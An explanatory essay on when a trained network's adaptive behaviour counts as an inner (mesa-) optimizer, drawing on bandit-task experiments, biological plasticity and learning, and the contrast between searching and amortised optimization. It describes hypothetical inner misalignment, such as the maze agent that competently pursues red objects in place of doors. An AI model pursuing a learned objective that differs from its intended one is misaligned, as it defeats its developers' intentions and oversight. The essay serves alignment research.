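# When does a network's adaptive behaviour amount to an inner optimizer with its own objective?

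## Networks that adapt while their weights stay fixed

An inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained neural network that itself runs an optimization process. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term to describe a safety problem in which a network could competently optimize for something other than what its training rewarded. Researchers still disagree about which networks qualify. The hard cases are networks that adapt their behaviour to new circumstances without being retrained. Some researchers think that training has produced a second learning process inside these networks, while others think that each network is a fixed function giving different outputs for different inputs, as any function does.

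### Weights, activations and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of sorting photographs of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network has to turn them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Inside the network, many simple units pass numbers to one another. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they stay the same from one picture to the next. The activations are the values the units take as a picture passes through, so each picture produces a new set.

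Training means finding good weights. The programmer chooses a loss function, a single number that is large when the network's outputs are bad. A common choice is the squared error,

L = ½ Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the correct answer and ŷᵢ is the network's output. Schmidgall, Achterberg and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-inspired learning in artificial neural networks*, lay out the usual procedure. An example goes forward through the network and yields an output, and so a loss. Backpropagation then works backward through the layers and computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight w then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

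w ← w − α ∂L/∂w

The learning rate α sets the size of each step. After many rounds, the weights settle at values that give a low loss. Reinforcement learning has no correct answer to compare with, only a reward that follows from the network's actions, and training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. Both kinds of training are clearly optimization, since they move through possible settings of the weights toward ones that score better. Setting α to zero freezes the weights.

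A network with frozen weights computes one fixed function, but it can still behave adaptively if its input includes a record of what has happened so far. There are two common ways to supply this record. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, as a memory. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in the whole preceding text (its context) each time it produces the next word. In both, the same weights can give one action at step 1 and another at step 50 because the activations differ. This is in-context adaptation. It is usually called in-context learning when the input contains examples to learn from, and, as Schmidgall and colleagues put it, it works "purely within the network activations". In-weights learning, by contrast, is stored in the weights during training.

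If a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then stops after "goodbye", a language model will produce a French word even though nobody has retrained it for translation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that such cases are a small part of a much broader range. They count a task as requiring in-context learning if the best policy that sees the earlier observations does better than the best policy that sees only the current observation and the time. This definition includes following instructions, playing a role and working out what a pronoun refers to. Their simplest case is a memory task, in which the network receives an item, waits, and reproduces it. They concede that this hardly seems to count as learning, though a network can do it with items that never appeared in training. If storing and repeating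 an item is in-context learning, then in-context learning alone is not enough to make a network an optimizer.

### The bandit network

The example used from here on comes from *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), in which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on two-armed slot machines, known as bandits. One arm paid 1 with probability p₁ and the other paid 1 with probability p₂; otherwise they paid 0. For every new machine, the researchers drew both probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and reset the network's memory. The network had 100 pulls on each machine. Before every pull, it received as input which arm it had just pulled, what that arm had paid, and the number of the current pull.

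The network trained on 20,000 machines while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the total payout. The researchers then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new machines. Each arm was equally likely to be the better one, so the network could not do well by always choosing the left or always choosing the right. It tried both arms of a new machine and settled on the better one.

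Wang and colleagues scored it by regret, the expected payout lost by pulling the wrong arm:

R = Σ (μ* − μₐ)

Here μ* is the average payout of the better arm, μₐ is that of the arm pulled, and the sum runs over all the pulls. On a machine whose arms pay 0.8 and 0.3 on average, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret. The network ended with less regret than two standard bandit methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, and with more than the Gittins index, which served as the optimal benchmark. These figures are averages over the best 5 of 100 randomly chosen training configurations, so they are better evidence of what this kind of training can produce than of what it usually produces. When the researchers removed only the payout from the network's input, performance fell to chance, so the network was relying on the payouts to choose well within an episode.

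Similar training can also produce a network that does not adapt. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, used machines with one arm that always paid 0 and another that lost money on average but was sometimes the better choice. When the machines varied a lot and payouts were not too noisy, the trained networks explored before choosing an arm. When the machines varied little, or payouts were too noisy for 100 pulls to be informative, the networks took the safe arm every time. Close to the boundary between these conditions, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting values. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, and the rest learned from it. Because all 1,000 had the same reward and distribution of machines, a description of the training set-up would not have revealed which kind of network each run produced.

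*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that a transformer playing three-armed bandits explored only when the same bandit remained long enough for the information to be useful and the context was long enough to hold that information.

Current language models show a rougher version of the same behaviour without special training on bandits. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice between three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and included the results so far in the prompt. They scaled regret so that 0 means choosing the best arm on every turn and 1 means choosing the worst. When the arms had meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as the UCB method, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47. The researchers then labelled the worst arm "Highest"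 and the best arm "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task, and in one of the stories OLMo chose the worst arm every time, for a regret of 1.00. These labels affected Gemini much less. A language model's choices in a bandit task can therefore depend both on the rewards in its context and on associations from its training text, and the associations are sometimes overwhelming. Anyone who claims that such a model is optimizing for reward has to account for both influences.

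### Base objectives, inner objectives and a red door

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through weights, and so is a planning program that compares routes. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone don't show that it is one.

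The base optimizer is the training process that sets the weights, and the base objective is the score it uses to select them. For the bandit network, these are the reinforcement learning algorithm and the total payout. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is an inner optimizer, and its inner objective is the criterion it uses to choose among its options. (Hubinger and colleagues write "mesa-optimizer" and "mesa-objective", with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".) The programmers write down the base objective but not the inner objective, which is whatever criterion training found that gave good results on the training tasks.

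An observer can guess at a system's objective from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues call this inferred objective the behavioural objective, and formally define it as what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward function from actions, would recover. Every system has one, though it may be as trivial as the bottle cap's, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

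"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses an agent in a maze to show how base and inner objectives can differ. During training, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward, so training does not favour a network with one objective over a network with the other. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, fail to find its way anywhere, or navigate skilfully to a red object. In the last case, its abilities have carried over to the new maze, but it has the wrong objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making an inner optimizer's objective agree with the base objective. Whether the base objective matches what the programmers wanted is a separate problem, called outer alignment.

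The red-door thought experiment leaves open how the agent chooses its route. An agent that compared possible routes by how close they came to something red would end up at the red object, but so might one with only a trained habit of turning toward red. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a model with an internal objective from a bundle of heuristics that yields the same results, and gave this as a reason to define optimizers by their internals. The 2019 definition is still a starting point, and later sections take up the arguments over it. "Risks from Learned Optimization", which introduced the definition, notes that it is unclear whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective. On the bandit network, the paper says only that this line of research seemed the closest of any to producing inner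 optimizers, and it attributes the stronger claim to Wang and colleagues.

### Two questions and four views

The bandit network is an inner optimizer with its own objective only if it carries out optimization as it adapts and the objective is its own. These are separate questions, and the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other.

In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), a language model proposes parameter values for a simulation, then uses the simulated outputs and remaining errors to propose better ones, repeating this to reduce the calibration error. This loop is naturally described as optimization, but the researchers chose the objective and gave it to the model as part of the task. If the prompt specified a different error measure, the model would presumably reduce that one instead, with the same weights.

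In a game-playing program, a network can supply a learned objective without doing any search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best chess and Go systems at the time combined a hand-written tree search with a learned network. They also consider designs in which the network supplies only the objective and ordinary code does all the searching. In such a design, training encodes the objective in the weights without a programmer ever writing it out, and the network only scores the positions it receives.

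The bandit network is harder to classify. Its weights must determine that a payout counts in an arm's favour, even though the rewards arrive through the input and make the objective look external. A 1 in the input is only a number, and if Wang and colleagues had trained the same network to keep payouts low, it would have received the same ones and zeros and learned to settle on the worse arm. The weights may encode an objective, or only a habit of repeating choices that were rewarded.

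The literature divides into four views of such networks. All four are consistent with the reported bandit scores, but they differ on what those scores measure.

- Internal search is required: a network is an inner optimizer only if it compares options inside itself and picks among them by a criterion that it represents, as in the 2019 definition.
- Steering toward a target is enough, so a network qualifies if it acts on the world in ways that bring it toward some target, whether or not it compares any options along the way.
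- A learning algorithm running in the activations counts, which is how Wang and colleagues read their own result: one reinforcement learning algorithm trained the network, and the network's changing activations carry out a second.
- Adaptation is only conditioning on evidence: as a critical reply to the forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* argued, nobody can play an unknown machine well without taking its past payouts into account, so a well-trained network was bound to do so, and its doing so is no sign of a search algorithm inside.

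## How biologists separate plasticity, reaction norms and learning

Biologists faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. An animal's genes stay the same throughout its life, much as a frozen network's weights do, while its body and behaviour adjust to its conditions. Some of these adjustments are learning and others, such as skin tanning in the sun, plainly aren't. Biologists have had to work out what distinguishes learning from other kinds of adjustment, and their criteria can be tried on a network like the one that Wang and colleagues trained on bandit tasks.

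### Plasticity and reaction norms

Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype (a particular set of genes) to produce different traits in different environments. A common example is the water flea *Daphnia*, a small freshwater crustacean. Fish, backswimmers and midge larvae eat *Daphnia* and release chemicals into the water. *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability* (Matthey-Doret, Draghi and Whitlock, 2020) describes how several *Daphnia* species react to these chemicals by growing a long, protective helmet on the head. Chemicals from crushed members of their own species also trigger a response. Because *Daphnia* can reproduce asexually, a researcher can raise genetically identical animals in water with and without the chemicals and be fairly sure that the water caused any differences between them.

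A reaction norm is the function that maps each environment to the traits a given genotype produces there. Richard Woltereck, a zoologist at Leipzig, introduced the idea in 1909. He also worked with *Daphnia*, but varied the food supply rather than the predators. According to Peirson's *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, Woltereck bred genetically uniform lines from different ponds, raised them at several nutrient levels, and plotted head height against nutrients. Each line gave a different curve. Woltereck concluded that a genotype fixes a range of possible head heights and the conditions that produce each one. He used *Reaktionsnorm* for the whole collection of such curves, but later biologists used "reaction norm" for a single curve.

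In symbols, a reaction norm is

z = g(e)

where e is the environment, z is the trait, and the function g depends on the genotype. The simplest case is a straight line:

z = a + be

Here a is the trait value when e is 0, and b is how much the trait changes for each unit of e. Suppose e measures predator chemicals in the water on a scale from 0 to 1, and a genotype has a = 0.2 mm and b = 0.5 mm. It grows a 0.2 mm helmet in clean water and a 0.7 mm helmet when e is 1. A genotype with b = 0 grows the same size helmet at every value of e, so it isn't plastic for this trait.

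The terms a and b need not correspond to two things inside the animal. The intercept, a, depends partly on where the researcher starts the scale. If the chemical scale above started from its midpoint, a would become 0.45 mm, although no animal had changed. *Estimating (Non)Linear Selection on Reaction Norms* discusses how conclusions about the slopes can also depend on where the researcher centres the intercepts. In some species, separate genetic or physiological mechanisms do regulate how plastic a trait is, but finding them takes further work on the animal. A formula can perfectly predict an organism's responses, or a network's choices, without its terms corresponding to any of the parts inside.

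### Developmental and reversible plasticity

Developmental plasticity changes how an organism grows, often permanently. Reversible plasticity turns existing abilities on and off. Snell-Rood and Ehlman, in a chapter of *Phenotypic Plasticity & Evolution* (2021), edited by Pfennig, link this difference to how fast environments change. When conditions vary from one generation to the next but stay steady within a lifetime, natural selection tends to favour an early cue that sets the course of development. It tends to favour reversible responses when conditions change several times within a lifetime. Both kinds of plasticity need a cue that reliably predicts future conditions, because without one the animal risks developing the wrong trait.

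Chenard and Duckworth, writing in Pfennig's volume, advise against treating behaviour as a specially plastic class of traits. They point out that a snake's gut begins to enlarge within minutes of a meal, which is a reversible change but not a behavioural one. They also note that behaviour can be lasting, as when some animals imprint early on a preference and keep it.

Some researchers use "plasticity" only for lasting changes in structure, and "flexibility" for rearranging existing abilities without changing the structure. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* mentions this usage as an alternative to its own broader one. Under the narrower usage, a network with frozen weights could be flexible but not plastic, if weights are the right counterpart to biological structure. But the bandit network's activations carry information from one pull to the next, so a long-lived pattern of activations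 could reasonably count as structure too.

### Kinds of learning

In habituation, an organism responds less and less to a repeated, harmless stimulus. The sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when shaken. Gagliano and colleagues dropped potted plants repeatedly until they stopped folding, and found that the effect was still there a month later, which makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. In sensitization, repeated exposure strengthens a response instead. Neither process requires the organism to connect one event with another.

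In Pavlovian conditioning, the best-known form of associative learning, a neutral stimulus comes to trigger a response because it reliably predicts something attractive or aversive. Pavlov's dog salivated at a bell that had come before food, and the food arrived whatever the dog did. In instrumental learning, the consequences of an action change how often the animal performs it, as when a rat presses a lever more often because pressing has produced food. The bandit task is instrumental because the payout depends on which arm the network pulls.

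These two kinds of learning are easy to confuse, because an organism can do more of something useful without learning that it is useful. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes a case involving *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. In 1940 French put paramecia in a narrow tube and found that, over repeated trials, they got faster at escaping by swimming downward. A natural interpretation was that contact with the walls was aversive and the cells had learned which movement brought relief. Hinkle and Wood later tested *Stentor*, another single-celled organism, in a tube with the exit at the top. The cells still increased their downward swimming, even though it took them away from the exit, so the change in *Stentor* wasn't a response to the consequences of swimming down.

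### The dispute over single cells

Beatrice Gelber's experiments are central to the argument over whether a single cell can learn by association. In 1952 she repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture of *Paramecium aurelia* for 15 seconds at a time. On every third training trial she coated the wire with bacteria, which paramecia eat. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. Cells exposed only to a clean wire during training showed no such increase.

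Donald Jensen objected that training might have changed the water, because the coated wire could have left food behind, and he did find many bacteria near the wire after training. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the culture between trials and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then reproduced her effect, but when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial, the cells no longer gathered at the wire. They concluded that leftover food had attracted the cells.

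Gershman and colleagues think that Gelber was right and that her critics won for poor reasons. They suggest that stirring broke the association, because the wire no longer predicted food once food was everywhere, and animals stop responding to a signal that has lost its predictive value. But both explanations predict that the cells will leave the wire after stirring, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. Gelber's clean-wire group doesn't settle the matter either, because no bacteria entered the water in that condition. Moving trained cells into fresh fluid before the test would be more informative, because they would leave the leftover food behind but keep any memory they had formed.

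A later experiment avoided the problem of leftover food by pairing vibration with electric shock. Gershman and colleagues report that *Paramecium* learned to avoid the vibration, and that the learning disappeared when vibration and shock were presented independently. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* states that what appears to be the same experiment did not rule out sensitization or pseudo-conditioning (a general jumpiness after shocks, which needs no pairing). More recently, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) reported conditioned responses in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*. The evidence for associative learning in single cells is stronger than its reputation suggests, but the question is not settled.

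Biologists also disagree about what counts as learning. Gershman and colleagues write that learning, broadly defined, is any lasting, adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. They add that this definition includes things most researchers want to exclude, such as maturation and shifts in motivation. Researchers therefore usually add a mechanism to the definition, but they disagree about which one. Some identify learning with forming and strengthening associations, which neuroscientists usually locate in the synapses between neurons. Others identify it with extracting information from experience and storing it for later use. A single cell has no synapses, so a strictly synaptic definition rules out learning in *Paramecium* whatever experiments show.

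Other definitions are wider still. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, quotes one that counts physical development and the maturing of the nervous system as mechanisms of learning if they produce adaptive changes during an individual's lifetime. Under that definition, growing a helmet in fish-scented water would apparently be learning. Chenard and Duckworth's criterion is the storage and recall of information that alters later behaviour, and they describe bacteria that keep fragments of viral DNA as remembering past infections. *What are the costs of learning?* notes that biologists often treat learning as a special type of phenotypic plasticity, which leaves the question of what distinguishes it from other types. The paper defines learning by the building of experience into memory.

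### A fixed rule that improves with experience

Getting better with experience looks like a good candidate. A small calculation shows why it isn't enough.

Suppose a young animal has to match a trait, such as the thickness of its shell, to the dangers of the place where it lives. Let θ be the best value of the trait there, measured from the species average. Across all the places where such animals live, θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The animal can't observe θ directly, but it receives a series of cues, each equal to θ plus independent noise with a variance of 1.

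A simple rule is to average the n cues received so far and multiply the average by some number c. Averaging n cues cuts the variance of the noise to 1/n, so the expected squared error of the trait is

E(z − θ)² = (1 − c)² + c²/n

The first term is the error from shrinking the average toward zero, and the second is the error from letting noise through. Setting c to 1 removes the first but admits all the noise. Setting it to 0 shuts out the noise and ignores the cues completely. The total is smallest when

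c = n/(n + 1)

and substituting this value gives an expected squared error of 1/(n + 1).

With no cues, the animal grows the average shell and the error is 1. The error falls to 0.5 after one cue, 0.2 after four and 0.1 after nine. Suppose an animal receives the cues 2, 1, 3 and 2. After the first, it multiplies 2 by 1/2 and aims for a thickness of 1. After all four, the average cue is again 2, but the multiplier is 4/5, so the animal aims for 1.6. It has become more accurate on average and departs further from the species norm, as we'd expect of a learner. But natural selection could have built in the whole rule before the animal hatched, and experience doesn't change it.

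The same rule can be written in a way that looks much more like learning. Start with z₀ = 0, and after each cue set

zₙ = zₙ₋₁ + (eₙ − zₙ₋₁)/(n + 1)

The animal now holds a current estimate, compares it with each new cue, and corrects a fraction of the difference. For the cues 2, 1, 3 and 2, the estimates are 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.6, as before. Each correction is a step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(eₙ − z)², with a learning rate that falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. The averaging rule and the error-correcting rule give the same output for every series of cues, so someone who watched only the shells could not tell which one the animal was using.

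### Learning as a reaction norm over histories

Now let h stand for everything that has happened to an organism so far, including its own actions and their results. Its next action is

z = G(h)

and G is a reaction norm whose "environment" is an entire history. If the organism behaves partly at random, G gives a probability for each action instead of a single action. This works for any learner at all. A rat starts life with certain genes and a body that changes by certain rules, so once its history is given, so are the chances of its turning left in a maze. The bandit network fits the same description, with its weights in the place of the genotype and the record of pulls and payouts in the place of the environment.

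Biologists sometimes treat the way an organism responds to its environment as an inherited trait. Ng and Kinjo (2022), in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution*, observe that conventional models of inherited traits either ignore interactions between genes and environments or count the response to a particular cue as part of what the genes encode. *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* follows Woltereck in treating the reaction norm itself as the trait that evolves. A response to a sequence of ten thousand cues could be treated the same way.

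The parallel with neural networks also goes beyond the verbal. Ng and Kinjo review a family of models in which genes switch one another on and off during development:

xᵢ(s + 1) = σ(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(s))

Here xᵢ(s) is the activity of gene i at stage s of development, Wᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j on gene i, and σ is a function that turns the summed effects into a new level of activity. W represents the genome and stays fixed for the individual's life. In some of these models, the environment sets the starting activities and the adult trait is the pattern the genes finally settle into. This is also the equation of a recurrent neural network. A fixed matrix with changing activity can therefore produce both a helmet that grows in response to predators and a choice of arm that responds to payouts, so we can't tell from the equation's general form that one is learning and the other isn't.

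Each pull of a two-armed bandit has four possible results (two arms, each of which either pays or doesn't), so there are 4¹⁰ or 1,048,576 possible histories after 10 pulls and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ after 100. No network stores a separate answer for each history, so it must use some more compact computation. But the shell-growing animal's computation is compact too, because it needs to keep only a running total and a count.

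Everything that adapts can be described by z = G(h), a fixed function from histories to actions, and this is as true of a rat as of the bandit network. The description therefore can't be evidence against learning in any particular case. For the same reason, useful dependence on history is no evidence that a network learns as a rat does. To distinguish the network's adaptation from the rat's, we need to know more about the function or how the system computes it.

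### Lasting change and unselected responses

One possible criterion for learning is that it leaves a lasting change in the organism. This separates learning from a blink but not from developmental plasticity, since a *Daphnia* helmet outlasts the cue that started it. Chenard and Duckworth also describe experiments in which pricking a leaf of a young *Bidens pilosus* plant directed the growth of new buds days or weeks afterward. The shell-growing animal stores a running total, which is a lasting change by any ordinary standard. The criterion also leaves open how long a change must last. The bandit network's memory lasts only until the next reset, but that covers all the time it spends with a machine.

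A more promising idea is that learning can produce good responses that natural selection never favoured in the past. Selection shapes a reaction norm only across environments that ancestors encountered, and *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* accordingly describes the norm as adaptive only within a certain range of conditions. *Daphnia* would presumably not grow a helmet in response to a new predator that gave off none of the familiar chemicals. But a laboratory rat can learn to press a lever to get food, which no wild rat ever did.

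Mere novelty isn't sufficient, however. The shell-growing animal can respond well to an average cue of 3.71 even if none of its ancestors ever received exactly that average, because the rule covers all numbers alike. The telling case is one in which the relation between cue and best trait has changed. Suppose the animal hatches in a place where every cue is reversed, so that it receives −θ plus noise. The expected squared error becomes

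E(z − θ)² = (1 + c)² + c²/n

With the old multiplier c = n/(n + 1), the error is 2.5 after one cue and 3.4 after four, and it approaches 4 with more cues. An animal that ignored its cues would have an error of 1. Experience now increases the animal's error, and nothing in the rule can detect this.

An animal that could try thicker and thinner shells and detect which served it better might discover that the cue had been reversed. But a fixed rule could also pass this test. If the animal's ancestors had sometimes lived in places with reversed cues, selection could have produced a larger fixed rule that infers from the evidence which kind of place this is. Whether a response counts as new therefore depends on the conditions the lineage has faced, and the fossil record of those conditions is usually poor. The records are better for a trained network, although a large training set may cover many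 more situations than its developers had in mind.

### Developmental selection

Some kinds of plasticity depend on how well a trait is working. One of these, developmental selection, produces variants within a lifetime and keeps those that an internal standard favours. Matthey-Doret and colleagues recount that Emilie Snell-Rood described it in 2012 as a process with two parts, in which the organism produces a range of traits, then assesses how each performs and biases further development toward the best. Snell-Rood calls this "phenotype sampling" in her conference abstract *Exploration in Development*, and finds it in muscles, the circulatory system, acquired immunity and learning. The immune system is perhaps the clearest case outside behaviour. The body makes cells with many different receptors, and those that bind to an invader multiply.

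Ng and Kinjo distinguish the environment as "inducer", which triggers a trait, from the environment as "selector", which separates well-adapted traits from poorly adapted ones. In *Daphnia*, the scent of fish induces the helmet, and the fish select by eating animals with poorly adapted heads. This selection works across generations, since an animal that has been eaten can't adjust its traits. Under developmental selection, some of the selection happens within one life, so the organism needs an internal signal that stands in for success.

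Matthey-Doret and colleagues simulated the difference. They evolved populations of 10,000 single-celled organisms, each of which developed one trait over 300 simulated minutes through a network of interacting genes. In one version, the genes received an environmental signal, whose strength depended on the best trait value P* for the current conditions. In the other, they received a performance signal proportional to

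|P(t) − P*|

where P(t) is the trait's value at time t. This signal fades as the trait approaches its best value. Plastic organisms that used the environmental signal developed more erratically than non-plastic ones, because noise in the signal and in the genes passed through to the trait. Those that used the performance signal didn't pay this price, since the feedback corrected random errors along the way.

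Performance signals were also useful in a constant environment, where they helped correct errors in growth. Populations that evolved to use them there could already respond adaptively when conditions first changed. Frank, Hull and colleagues, and Snell-Rood had all suggested that organisms with performance signals should cope better with new environments, and the simulation shows one way this could happen. The result bears directly on the idea of responses that selection never favoured, because these lineages had no history of varied environments in which a set of switches could have evolved.

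The model makes a large assumption, which the researchers state openly, that structures outside the evolving gene network supply the signal. The simulation calculates the distance from the best trait value and delivers it to the cell. A real organism has no access to that distance and has to use something that usually correlates with it. Bone cells, for example, sense mechanical strain and pass the information to other cells that build up or break down bone. Tennis players have 13% more bone mineral in the dominant arm than in the other. Strain is a proxy for the risk of fracture, but it can change without a matching change in that risk.

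The simulated cell also doesn't compare variants in any strong sense. Its trait starts at zero and can only grow, so the cell can't try a large value and then return to a smaller one that worked better. It uses feedback to approach a target, which differs considerably from generating several candidates and keeping the best, though biologists group both together. Whether either amounts to agency is a separate question.

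Snell-Rood lists time, energy and the machinery for processing information among the demands of trying things out. Snell-Rood and Ehlman expect learning-like plasticity to burden the individual in ways that a simple developmental switch does not. The bandit network likewise builds up regret while it tries both arms. A *Daphnia* with a reliable chemical cue can grow the helmet without trials.

### Why instrumental learning needs an internal standard

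Instrumental learning is developmental selection applied to actions, and it can't work without some standard of what counts as a good result. Consider a simple version. An animal has a tendency pₐ to perform action a. It performs the action, outcome o follows, and the tendency changes:

pₐ ← pₐ + α(r(o) − r̄)

Here r(o) is the value that the animal's reinforcement system gives to the outcome, r̄ is the average value of recent outcomes, and α sets the size of the change. If a rat presses a lever and gets sugar, r(o) is above average and pressing becomes more likely; if it gets a shock, r(o) is below average and pressing becomes less likely. Without r, the rat could still notice that sugar or a shock follows from pressing the lever, but nothing would determine whether it should press more or less.

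A rat can acquire new standards. For example, a click that has often come before food can itself reinforce an action. But the click gained its value from the food, and any such chain must start with outcomes that count as good or bad before the rat has learned anything about them. These outcomes are the built-in part of the standard, and although evolution put them there, they are still part of the rat.

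The *Daphnia* rule z = g(e) contains no counterpart to r. It takes in a chemical concentration and gives out a helmet, and there is no step at which the success of the helmet affects anything. Put *Daphnia* in fish-scented water with no fish, and they will grow helmets that protect them from nothing. The rule can still be excellent, but the process that judged it excellent was natural selection, working on earlier generations. The shell-growing animal is in the same position. We used squared error to find the best multiplier, and selection might have favoured that multiplier because shells with large errors were fatal, but the animal itself never calculates how far its shell is from θ. (The error-correcting version of its rule does compare each cue with the current estimate. That comparison measures surprise, and it would be just as large whether or not the shell was doing the animal any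 good.)

An internal standard in this sense can be simple. It might consist of a sugar receptor whose activity strengthens recently used connections, in an animal that has no representation of sugar as a goal. Such a standard falls short of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Having a standard also doesn't make something a learner. Bone has one, if strain counts, but few people would say that bone learns when it thickens in a tennis player's arm.

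The bandit network might contain a component that functions as r, ranking outcomes and adjusting the network's tendency to pull each arm accordingly. Or it might treat "left arm, 1" as a cue that favours the left arm, much as *Daphnia* respond to the scent of fish by growing a helmet. In that case, training alone would explain why the response is useful. Either network would repeat choices that had been rewarded, but the two should behave differently when the value of an outcome changes and the record of past pulls does not. Psychologists devised devaluation tests to draw much the same distinction in rats.

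## Internal search or steering toward a target: two definitions of an optimizer

Suppose part of the bandit network did rank payouts and adjust the network's choices accordingly. The network would then have an internal standard, but Hubinger and colleagues still wouldn't call it an optimizer unless it also searched internally through possible choices. Other researchers find this too narrow and would count any system that reliably steers the world toward some target, whatever happens inside it. Both definitions exclude a bottle cap and include a chess program that looks ahead, but only the second includes thermostats, guided missiles, bacteria and plants.

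### The case for requiring search

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose from its goal. The purpose is whatever a designer or training process selected the system to do, and the goal is whatever the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Every trained network has a purpose but may not have a goal. If producing reliable results were enough to have a goal, every well-made tool would have one, even a bottle cap, and asking whether a tool's goal matched its maker's would have little point.

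Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to living things. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance and aren't trying to achieve anything. Humans also run goal-directed optimization in their brains, which is why they can do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, and can act against evolution's "objective", for instance by deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

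The best reason for requiring search is that it helps us predict what a network will do in unfamiliar situations. Once training ends, the base objective has no further effect on the network's behaviour. If the network chooses by searching, its inner objective determines its choices, and we should expect it to pursue that objective competently even where the base objective would favour something else. If it relies on a collection of heuristics, some will fail or misfire in a new situation, but there is no obvious reason for them all to favour the same wrong outcome. Abram Demski prefers a broader definition but sets out a version of this argument in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021). In his version, one misaligned habit is little reason to expect another that serves the same misaligned goal, unless the system has compressed its strategies into an explicit objective.

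Raymond Douglas draws a related distinction in *Optimisation* (2026) between behaviour shaped by selection to achieve an outcome and behaviour guided by predictions of that outcome. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic and a hacker who breaks into a secure computer have both overcome a defence, but only the hacker had to predict anything. Douglas expects only the hacker's kind of success to carry over well to new defences.

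These arguments make search a plausible sign of a coherent objective, but they don't show that only search can produce one. Hubinger and colleagues leave that question open. They write in a footnote that their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search provides enough structure to expect one.

### Direct and amortised optimization

A system can also benefit from a search that somebody else has already done. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), calls an optimizer direct if it works out an answer afresh for each situation:

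a = argmaxₐ R(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an option, and R is the score that the system is trying to make as large as possible. A chess program that explores a tree of possible moves before choosing one is the standard example. An amortised optimizer learns a function from situations to answers instead. Given a collection of situations sᵢ and good answers aᵢ, training looks for the weights φ that reproduce the answers most closely:

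φ* = argmin_φ Σ L(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where L measures the error. After that, the system computes f_φ*(s) whenever it needs an answer. The search was expensive, but training paid for it once and spread the cost over many cheap uses, which is what "amortised" means. Reinforcement learning without a model of the world is also amortised in Millidge's sense, although it has no list of correct answers and has to use rewards to improve the function.

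A planner can use extra computing time to look further ahead, and may find a move unlike any it has made before. An amortised player does not benefit from the extra time, and in positions far from its training examples, the quality of its moves depends on how well the learned function generalises. Millidge concludes that amortised systems are probably safer, since their behaviour should stay closer to what their developers have already seen. Many real systems combine the two, as the best chess and Go programs of 2019 did. People also seem to combine them, acting on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important enough.

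In these terms, an inner optimizer in the 2019 sense is a direct optimizer that amortised training has built inside the learned function. Millidge thought direct optimization would be hard within a single pass through a network, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and no easy way to branch. It could happen more easily across several passes if each pass could leave information for the next, as when a language model writes out its working and reads it back.

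Tic-tac-toe shows why critics doubt that the distinction should decide what counts as an optimizer. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so it has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements. One program could try every continuation before each move, and another could look up the same moves in a table generated by the first. The two would play identically, but only the first would meet the search definition. In "Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles", Demski argues that a searching system and a non-searching one are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the harm would come from what they do.

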